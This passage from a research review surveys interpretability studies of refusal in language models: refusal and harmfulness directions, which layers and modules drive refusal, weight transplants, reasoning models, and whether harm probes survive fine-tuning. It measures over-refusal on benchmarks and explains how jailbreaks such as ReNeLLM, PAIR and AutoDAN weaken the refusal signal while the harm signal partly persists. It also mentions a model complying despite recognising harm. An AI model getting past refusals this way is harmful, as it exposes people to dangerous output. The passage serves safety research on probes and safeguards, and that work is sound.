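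Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to establish the direction, and the model depends on it more later in training. Tülu fits this pattern, because removing its own direction also had a limited effect. Before preference training, a model may have other ways to produce a refusal. But each stage of OLMo-2's training used different data as well as a different method, so the comparison can't show whether DPO itself caused the change.

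Labunets also offers an explanation of how training could produce such a direction. In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the model is penalised when it gives a low probability to the first token of the refusal, r. The output step has a vector w_k for every token k in the vocabulary. A small training step on the last layer's activation would move it in this direction:

w_r − Σ p_k · w_k

Here p_k is the probability that the model currently gives token k. The activation moves towards the vector for the refusal token and away from the average of all the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the only possible openings are "I", the refusal token, with vector (1, 0), and "Sure", with vector (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. The step is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8), which is towards "I" and away from "Sure".

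If nearly all refusals in the training data begin with "I", requests about bombs, fraud and malware all push the activations in much the same direction. The average activation for harmful requests therefore shifts that way, and a difference of means will detect the shift. In this account, the refusal direction is partly a by-product of how refusals begin.

To test this, Labunets calculated how training steps would change the activations of the finished model. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other text moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main direction of change had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign, which is a substantial match but far from complete. Because the calculation started from a model that could already refuse, it shows what this kind of training tends to do rather than what happened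 in the original training.

In a further experiment, Labunets taught the finished model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. When the openings were more varied, removing a single direction had less effect on the new refusals, even among models that refused at about the same rate. The wording of refusals can therefore affect how much a model depends on one direction. But this model had already received safety training, so it may have reused its existing refusal direction for the chemistry questions.

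### Three training methods from the same base models

If fine-tuning only connected an existing direction to refusal, different training methods should produce much the same direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B from their base versions with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method.

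In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.72 and 0.8 in the later layers of Gemma. The directions from training with reasoning differed more from both.

These differences are evidence against the simplest version of reuse. The directions may still share a component, since the Gemma directions from all three methods became more alike in the middle layers before separating again. Part of the difference may also come from the token that Nguyen and colleagues compared, if it comes before the reasoning. When a model reasons first, whether it refuses may depend on several sentences it has yet to write, so its activations before the reasoning may contain less information about whether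 it will refuse.

The methods also changed which parts of the network affected refusal. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues ran a harmful request but replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless request. They then looked at the score L, which compares the model's most likely refusal and compliance tokens:

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

An effect of 1 means that changing a single component moves the score to what it would be for a harmless request. A negative effect means that the change strengthens refusal. In Llama, one late MLP had an effect of 0.90 after training with reasoning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the component with the largest effect was an attention head at −0.33, which had been suppressing refusal. ORPO spread the effects over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods, so which components have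 the largest effects depends on the base model as well as the training method.

Some of these rankings are unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning.

The models also behaved differently. Each cell below shows the percentage of StrongREJECT jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer, followed by the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

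| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced the most over-refusal in every family and still allowed the largest number of successful jailbreaks. These models seem to have learned to refuse requests that sound dangerous, much like the weaker probes in earlier experiments. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with ORPO doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two supervised versions used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts with paired answers.

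### Can all of these results be right?

Most of the results are compatible, because projection, cosine and behavioural transfer measure different things. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for harm and one that pushes the model towards refusal. In the base model, harmful requests average (1, 0) and harmless ones average (0, 0). After fine-tuning, harmful requests average (1, 6) and harmless ones are unchanged. The harm number is the same, but harmful requests now also push the model strongly towards refusal.

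The base model's direction is (1, 0), and the fine-tuned model's is (1, 6). Their cosine is 1/√37, or about 0.16, close to the value for OLMo-3. The fine-tuned model's direction still works as a probe on the base model, where harmful requests average 0.16 along it and harmless ones average 0. Removing the base model's direction from the fine-tuned model leaves (0, 6), so the push towards refusal remains. Removing the fine-tuned model's own direction leaves (0, 0). The example therefore reproduces the successful projection, the low cosine and the failed transfer.

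A gap of 0.16 is only useful to a probe if activations otherwise vary little along the new direction. That is plausible, because Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction is among the directions along which OLMo-3 Instruct's activations vary least. In the example, the gap is much larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, but Arditi and colleagues found similar patterns in both. Their choice of token may explain the difference. At the newline after a request, a chat model's activations may already represent the harm but contain little of the push towards refusal.

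The example is too simple in one respect. If the second number were calculated from the first, removing the harm signal at every layer should also prevent the refusal, but in Llama it didn't. Either Llama's instruct model carries information about harm in several directions, or the base direction captured only part of the signal.

Fine-tuning can also reuse some of the processing that comes after the harm signal. In the 2024 tests, adding a chat model's refusal direction made base models refuse, so their later layers could already turn this direction into refusals, even if harmful requests didn't activate it strongly. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the chat model's direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, but removing the base model's direction left the chat model refusing 87% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning may have kept the base model's way of refusing and added others.

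Comparing one direction from each model could also understate what they share. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of prompts that cover different kinds of refusal, including requests that are incomplete or that a model can't fulfil. The refusal directions for these sets differed but had a large component in common. With the safety-refusal direction removed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets reduced refusals much more broadly. The "incompetent refusals" of some base models may share this component while differing from an instruct model's safety refusals.

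Qwen 1.5 0.5B doesn't fit the pattern in the larger models, because its chat version depended heavily on a direction from the base model. Its small size may be one reason. Another may be that its pretraining data already resembled post-training data, which would have given fine-tuning more to reuse. Repeating the test on SafeLM would be a good check of the pretraining-data explanation.

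## Where in the network are harm recognition and refusal found?

In instruct models, information about harm is clearest at the end of the request, and the refusal signal is clearest a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. Attention brings the information about harm to that point, and it is mainly the MLPs that turn it into the first words of a refusal. The depth at which this happens is less clear. One set of measurements points to the last quarter of the network and another to layers about a third of the way through, probably because they measure different things.

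### The end of the request and the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last template token after it in instruct models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens were missing. Both positions can reflect the whole request, so what the model computes between them must matter for refusal.

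Most requests can't show what that is, because a model usually refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the mistakes: harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations of correctly refused harmful requests, did the same for correctly accepted harmless ones, and measured which average each mistake was closer to. With cosine similarity, the score is:

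s = cos(x, average of refused harmful) − cos(x, average of accepted harmless)

If a mistake has a cosine of 0.8 with the first average and 0.6 with the second, s is 0.2, so the mistake is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the request's last token, the models' mistakes (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) grouped by harm. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the other harmful requests there, but closer to the harmless ones at the template's last token, where the mistakes grouped by behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request. The request's last token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model.

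Another possible explanation for this pattern is that the template's last token also represents harm, but wrongly in these cases. The model might accept a harmful request because it has come to treat the request as harmless. Grouping alone can't rule this out.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues used steering to separate the two explanations. They computed a harmfulness direction from the difference of means at the request's last token, and a refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusal rates whether the directions did different things.

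The reply-inversion test solves this with a question to which the right answer is affirmative when a request is harmful. It has three steps:

1. Put the request into a sentence, such as "User wants to make a cake", and ask whether it could cause harm. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Record the model's answer without steering.
3. Ask again while adding or subtracting one of the directions, and see whether the answer changes.

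The table shows the two examples that Zhao and colleagues give to illustrate their results.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changed both answers as a changed judgement about harm would. The refusal direction left the answer about the cake at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed. This is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is both the right answer and a typical refusal word. The answer about the bomb is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the answer changed to "No".

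So the two directions have different effects, but the test doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. A model that answers "No" to this question has still answered it, and its answer about the bomb is wrong. The direction may partly work by making negative words more likely, which would fit Labunets's account of how it could arise from the opening words of refusals.

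The result also helps explain why a chat model's refusal direction worked as a probe for harm in base models. Arditi and colleagues took those readings at positions before the template tokens where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. But Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models, and post-training may have created much of the division between the two positions.

### What attention and the MLPs contribute

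In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their instruct versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe for harm on the vector that each attention module and each MLP adds to the residual stream.

They measured refusal in a different way. They took the residual stream at some point in the network and passed it straight to the model's output step, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score z. The refusal evidence score compares a list R of refusal words with a list C of compliance words:

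refusal evidence = ln Σ_R e^z − ln Σ_C e^z

Refusal evidence is the log of the ratio of the probability of a refusal word to the probability of a compliance word. A module's refusal writing score is the refusal evidence just after the module minus the evidence just before it.

Suppose that, for a harmful request, refusal words have a probability of 6% before an MLP and compliance words have 12%. The refusal evidence is ln(0.06 / 0.12), or −0.69. After the MLP, the probabilities are 24% and 8%, and the evidence is 1.10. The MLP's writing score is the increase, 1.79. If the same MLP scores 0.22 on a harmless request, the gap between the two scores is 1.57. Weng and colleagues mostly report this gap, because a module that promotes refusal equally for all requests isn't responding to harm.

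The writing scores of all the modules add up to the total change in refusal evidence across the network. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the MLPs accounted for practically all of the gap in this total between harmful and harmless requests, contributing 12.32 compared with −0.05 for attention. The combined gap of 12.27 means that the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word, averaged on the logarithmic scale, were about 210,000 (e^12.27) times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

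Post-training had little effect on how well the probes detected harm. Their AUROC did not rise systematically for either kind of module, and the MLP probes tended to get slightly worse. But post-training increased the MLPs' net refusal writing in all 18 pairs, and attention's in 12. The table gives three other measures.

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, as a fraction of MLP writing towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
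| MLP writing towards refusal words, relative to matched lists of other words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Share of positive MLP writing from the last quarter of the network | 23% | 64% |

In the base models, the MLPs' contributions largely cancelled each other out, and the MLPs promoted refusal words hardly more than other words. In the instruct models, the contributions reinforced each other much more and were far more specific to refusal words. These results fit the OLMo-3 results, which suggest that post-training mainly adds a way to turn existing information about harm into refusals.

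The finding about attention calls for more caution. Attention probes detected harm better than MLP probes in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Adding the attention vectors made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while adding the MLP vectors made almost no difference. In an instruct model, however, Weng and colleagues took their readings at the template's last token, which is the same for every request. Information about the request can reach that token only through attention, so attention probes would probably do better in the early layers of almost any transformer. The experiments with Olmo 3 checkpoints suggested that even an untrained network gathers word counts this way. The result shows how information about harm reaches the template's last token, but the model may have computed much of that information at earlier tokens, partly with its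 MLPs.

### Is refusal really written in the last layers?

The rise from 23% to 64% suggests that post-training moves refusal towards the end of the network. But in that comparison, only the instruct models had chat templates, so the inputs also differed. In a control on six pairs, Weng and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and took the reading at the final colon.

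| Model | Net MLP writing, base | Net MLP writing, instruct | Last quarter's share, base | Last quarter's share, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Net writing still rose in all six pairs, though only slightly in two of them. The last quarter's share rose in only two pairs and fell in the other four. The shift to late layers therefore depends heavily on the input and is a less reliable result than the increase in refusal writing. The chat template may be responsible for much of the shift, but plain text is unusual input for an instruct model, so this control could understate what happens in normal use.

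The method also favours late layers because the output step is designed to read the final residual stream. Earlier layers may hold information in a form that this step can't turn into words, so an early layer could contribute a lot to a refusal and still have a writing score close to zero.

### Swapping activations between requests

Weng and colleagues tested whether one module's work depends on another's, which readings of the residual stream don't show. They used activation patching, the kind of swap that Reblitz-Richardson made in OLMo-3. With 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they ran each harmless request with attention vectors from its harmful partner, swapped in at the last token before the answer in a few selected layers. In a second run, they made the same swap but also reset the MLP vectors in selected later layers to their original values. They did the reverse for harmful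 requests.

If S is the final refusal evidence, the share of the effect that the reset removes is:

share removed = (S_swap − S_swap and reset) / (S_swap − S_original)

A share of 100% would mean the swapped attention affects refusal only through those MLPs. When the swap went from harmful to harmless requests, the share was 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. The complete answers mostly changed to match. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each model refused with written reasoning turned off.

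| Model | Original | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In Gemma, the swap quadrupled refusals of harmless requests, and resetting the MLPs undid almost all of the increase. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap had no effect on behaviour, so there was no increase to undo. Part of the reason may be that Qwen3.5 uses a different kind of attention in some of its layers, including one that Weng and colleagues patched.

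Resetting any later module might weaken the effect of an earlier change, so Weng and colleagues compared resetting the MLPs with resetting the attention modules in the same layers. They tested Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma on 50 new pairs. Resetting the MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the effect. Resetting attention removed at most 19%, and in two of the three models it made the effect larger. This is good evidence that the later MLPs matter more than the later attention modules.

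The choice of which MLPs to reset mattered less in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B. Resetting MLPs in randomly chosen later layers instead lowered the share removed from 65% to 30% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 82% to 74% in Gemma. Many MLPs seem to contribute to refusal in Gemma, so it would be misleading to say that refusal is located in a few of them.

### What a list of words can miss

The refusal evidence score depends on the words in the two lists. Weng and colleagues tried three alternatives on three models. One counted only the word "I" as a sign of refusal, because most of these models' refusals begin with it. The other two used the words that best distinguished each model's own refusals from its other answers. With every list, MLP writing was higher after post-training, and it exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 cases.

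The main result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words, but every list has the same weakness, because the score only measures whether the next word is likely to be a typical opening for a refusal. An answer can begin with "I" and go on to help, and a model can decline by changing the subject. This matters most for the comparison with base models, whose refusals are often worded differently. Some of the increase after post-training could come from models learning a standard way to begin a refusal, in addition to becoming more willing to refuse.

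### How jailbreaks affect recognition and refusal

Scoring recognition and refusal separately can help show why a jailbreak works. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. In those cases, a probe for harmfulness could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, which is the idea behind their safeguard, Latent Guard.

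Weng and colleagues found that the pattern depends on the attack. ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside another task, produced the weakest recognition in the attention probes and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN, which search automatically for prompts that get past a model's refusals, left more of the recognition signal intact but still led to little refusal writing. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins. A probe for harm should therefore catch some jailbreaks more easily than others, and attacks that disguise the request itself are likely to be the hardest to catch.

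The evidence on over-refusal is similarly mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the request's last token, wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. Weng and colleagues found that XSTest prompts that models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, but lower scores than truly harmful requests. Both findings can be true, because a request that sounds dangerous may raise the harm signal somewhat without resembling a typical harmful request.

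### Transplanting weights from a safer model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusal in a model's weights instead of its activations. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model with the same architecture and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. The weights went from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the first pair, and from saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B in the second.

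For each benchmark, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safer model refused and the other model answered. A hybrid with none of the safer model's weights would therefore refuse none of these prompts, and one with all of them would refuse every prompt. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights transplanted | From RealSafe-R1-7B | From saferlhf_ultra_sft |
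|---|---|---|
| All attention modules | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

The MLPs transferred much more refusal than the attention modules in every test, which agrees with the patching results. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B have about four times as many weights as the attention modules. The hybrid with RealSafe's MLPs also over-refused, rejecting 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the hybrid with RealSafe's attention modules rejected none.

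Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most additional refusals. Layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the network, were chosen first in all six searches, three for each pair of models. In five of the six searches, adding blocks later in the search sometimes reduced refusals, and six blocks often worked better than all the MLPs together. Each block's effect therefore depends on which others are present, so the search can't assign each layer a fixed share of the refusal behaviour.

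This does not necessarily conflict with the large contribution of late layers in Weng and colleagues' main results, because the two methods measure different things. Transplants show which weights must change for a less safe model to start refusing, while the writing score shows which modules push the output towards refusal words. A change a third of the way through the network could create a signal that later layers then turn into words.

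The Llama results support this explanation. The first half of the safer model's layers produced 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and the second half produced none, so the less safe model's late layers could already produce refusals given the right input from earlier layers. In the 2024 experiments, adding a chat model's refusal direction to a base model had a similar effect. The RealSafe results are less clear because the second half transferred at least as much refusal as the first.

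These pairs also don't isolate what safety fine-tuning adds to a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is already a post-trained reasoning model. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tune of Llama's instruct version, so its weights may also reflect ordinary instruction training.

### One direction or several?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This would make sense if a model represents fraud, violence and malware in partly different ways but refuses all three in much the same way. A probe trained on one category may then miss harm in another, even if the model refuses both.

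Refusal may also involve several directions, even in chat models where removing one is enough to prevent most refusals. Wollschlager and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal occupies a cone with several dimensions, as Zong and colleagues note. In the simplest case, a cone contains every mixture of two directions u and v with positive weights:

r = a·u + b·v, with a and b above 0

If every such mixture can cause refusal, a method that searches for a single direction will find one of them, and may find a different one with another dataset or token position. This could partly explain why studies report low cosine similarities between refusal directions that all affect behaviour. Differences between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the number of directions also varies between models.

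### Refusing because of harm and refusing because of ignorance

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, and another asks for something harmful or private. The other two are answerable versions with nearly the same wording. For example, a request for a phone number might name a fictional person in one version and a real private individual in another.

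Son and colleagues tested three instruct models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations at the prompt's final token between the refused prompts and their answerable versions.

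The two resulting directions were similar. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, and this layer was always between a quarter and half of the way through the network. Son and colleagues also calculated how much of each direction lies along the line midway between them. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, this is:

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2)

With a cosine c between 0.70 and 0.79, the shared part is 0.92 to 0.95. These higher values follow directly from c, so they are not further evidence.

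Son and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish prompts that lead to one kind of refusal from answerable versions of those prompts, then tested it on the other kind of refusal.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | Safety refusals | 82–86% |
| Safety refusals | Knowledge refusals | 81–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | Knowledge refusals | 95–96% |
| Knowledge refusals | Safety refusals | 58–63% |

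The safety probe worked about equally well on both kinds of refusal, while the knowledge probe was only a little better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and represents the reason more distinctly in later layers. If so, the safety probe mostly detects the shared commitment to refuse, and the knowledge probe detects something more specific. This could be the model's uncertainty or a simpler cue, such as an invented name. Such a cue would explain both the knowledge probe's very high accuracy on its own task and its near-chance accuracy on safety refusals.

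All these readings come from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. The two kinds of refusal might have much less in common at the request's last token. Still, a shared way of declining would fit the idea that base models learn to decline partly from ordinary human writing. Safety fine-tuning could then link harmful requests to this general response.

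### When models reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the visible answer, so a refusal can begin hundreds of tokens after the request. Weng and colleagues took readings from six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the assistant's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at three points within it and just before the answer.

Probes could detect harm at all six positions. Their AUROC fell during the reasoning, perhaps because the activations there also represent the details of the task, and recovered just before the answer. By contrast, the MLPs' total refusal writing in Qwen3-8B was never above 1.7 at the three points within the reasoning, but it reached 18.7 just before the answer. The median across the six models at that last position was 16.8. With reasoning turned off, it was 13.9, so the increase doesn't require a chain of thought.

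The word-based score will be low in the middle of a chain of thought whether or not the model goes on to refuse, because the next word there is part of the reasoning. "I'm sorry" would be out of place even if the model had already written that it should refuse. These results therefore don't show that refusal is determined only at the last moment. A probe trained to predict the final answer would better show how early a refusal becomes likely.

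The same difference in methods may explain an apparent conflict with a 2025 finding that refusal falls at the end of reasoning in some models. A general refusal signal could be strong during the reasoning and then weaken, while the probability of refusal words increases because the answer is about to start. The models' behaviour also matters, because the signal would be most likely to fall in a model that recognises the harm in its reasoning and then complies anyway. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same answers and separate refusals from harmful answers.

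The chain of thought also makes refusal harder to control from a single place. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) computes one refusal direction at the end of the request and another at the end of the reasoning, and it reports that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering with such directions. Similarly, in Weng and colleagues' patching experiment, swapping attention vectors just before the answer raised Gemma-4-12B's refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 when the model answered directly, but only from 8 to 9 when it reasoned first. By the time of the swap, the model may already have written in its reasoning that the request is harmless, and later tokens can attend to that text.

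## Do probes keep working after the model is fine-tuned?

A probe trained on a base model usually still scores harmful requests above harmless ones after developers fine-tune the model, but the probe's original threshold often no longer separates the two well. This matters because few people use a base model directly. Its developer turns it into an instruct model, other companies may turn that into a reasoning model, and customers fine-tune the result for their own purposes. Training a new probe each time would mean running labelled requests through every version.

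A frozen probe, trained on the original model, is a stricter test than a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model. A new probe can succeed if a linear classifier can find information about harm anywhere in the activations, while a frozen probe succeeds only if that information still lies along the direction it learned in the original model.

### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two fine-tuned versions of each model. One was the developer's own instruct model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a much larger DeepSeek model.

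Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. The safe prompts come in ten types, such as figures of speech, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types missing from its training data, together with their unsafe counterparts. The probes used the average activation over the last eight tokens. No model received a chat template, so a base model and its successors processed the same tokens.

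Tsatsos also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness direction, computed as the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | AUROC on the distilled model | AUROC on the instruct model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
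| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and larger rotations weren't clearly associated with larger losses. These estimates are rough. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a loss of 0.045, and it understates the uncertainty because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training data. A large loss is unlikely, but the results don't rule out a small one.

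Distillation rotated the harm direction by about as much as it rotated most of the 38 other directions that Tsatsos computed from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". All these angles are much smaller than the 81 degrees between OLMo-3's base direction and its refusal direction. But Reblitz-Richardson measured that angle at a template token just before the answer, where refusal has the most influence, while Tsatsos used the text of the request.

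The second test used OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Tsatsos took 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation models classified as safe, and 655 that they classified as toxic. The transferred probes' AUROC was between 0.015 lower and 0.053 higher than on the base models. Some of these probes were already weak on the base models. The one for Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.669, slightly above a text-only classifier's 0.640. A stable AUROC therefore shows that a probe has kept its original ability, which may mostly be detecting dangerous topics.

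Tsatsos ran the instruct models on bare requests, which isn't how people normally use them. The study also provides little evidence about whether probes keep working after reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, models trained from the same bases with reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as those bases, so a probe was unlikely to fail on them. AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

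### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

AUROC is a poor scale for measuring how much separation a rotation costs, because it flattens out as it approaches 1. A better measure is d′, the distance between the average harmful and average harmless score, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores within each group. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages d′ spreads and has a spread √2 times as large. The probability that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

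AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, and an AUROC of 0.50 to a d′ of 0.

Now suppose that the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal size, and that the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction. Seen along the probe's direction, the distance between the centres shrinks to cos θ of its full length. The spread stays the same, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For a rotation of 30 degrees and an original AUROC of 0.90:

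d′ = 1.81 × cos 30° = 1.81 × 0.866 ≈ 1.57

AUROC = Φ(1.57 / √2) ≈ 0.87

Even in this simple account, a rotation that looks large lowers AUROC by only about 0.03. Most of the measured losses were smaller, and several probes improved.

One reason is that cos θ gives the old probe's share of the total separation in the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning can increase that total. For example, harmful and harmless requests might differ by 1.81 along the probe's direction both before and after fine-tuning, but afterwards also differ by 1.05 along a second, perpendicular direction. The line between their centres would then have rotated by 30 degrees. A new probe could use both differences and reach an AUROC of 0.93, while the old probe would use only the first and stay at 0.90.

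Something like this happened in Tsatsos's models. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models, by 0.003 to 0.052. In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe's AUROC was 0.930. The old probe scored 0.897, compared with the 0.886 expected from a rotation of 35 degrees. It lost part of the available separation, but the distilled model had more separation than the base model, so the old probe's score fell by only 0.011.

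The second reason is that real activations don't form round clouds. If requests scatter twice as widely along the second direction in the example, the new difference is much less useful. The best linear probe would reach only 0.91, and the old probe would keep 96% of the available separation instead of 87%. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% on average, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. The evidence for this effect is weak, since it rests on four model families with wide intervals. In the instruct models, the old probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

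By the same calculation, a frozen probe would fail if the angle were large enough. At 81 degrees, cos θ is 0.16, and an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.58 unless fine-tuning had also moved the two groups much further apart.

### Old features that respond to new inputs

A probe tracks one direction, so it can't show what happens to the rest of the activation. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The study's dictionary had 65,536 features, and only 100 could be active at a time.

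Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and then used them on the instruct versions. The reconstructions became about 7% to 8% worse. Around 5 percentage points of that came from switching from web text to chat conversations, and only 2 to 3 came from switching models. The features learned from a base model therefore still describe most of the activations in its instruct version.

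The base and fine-tuned models often use different features for the same text. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. For example, if each model had 100 active features and they shared 50, the ratio would be 50/150, or 0.33. The measured ratios were between 0.1 and 0.5. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones.

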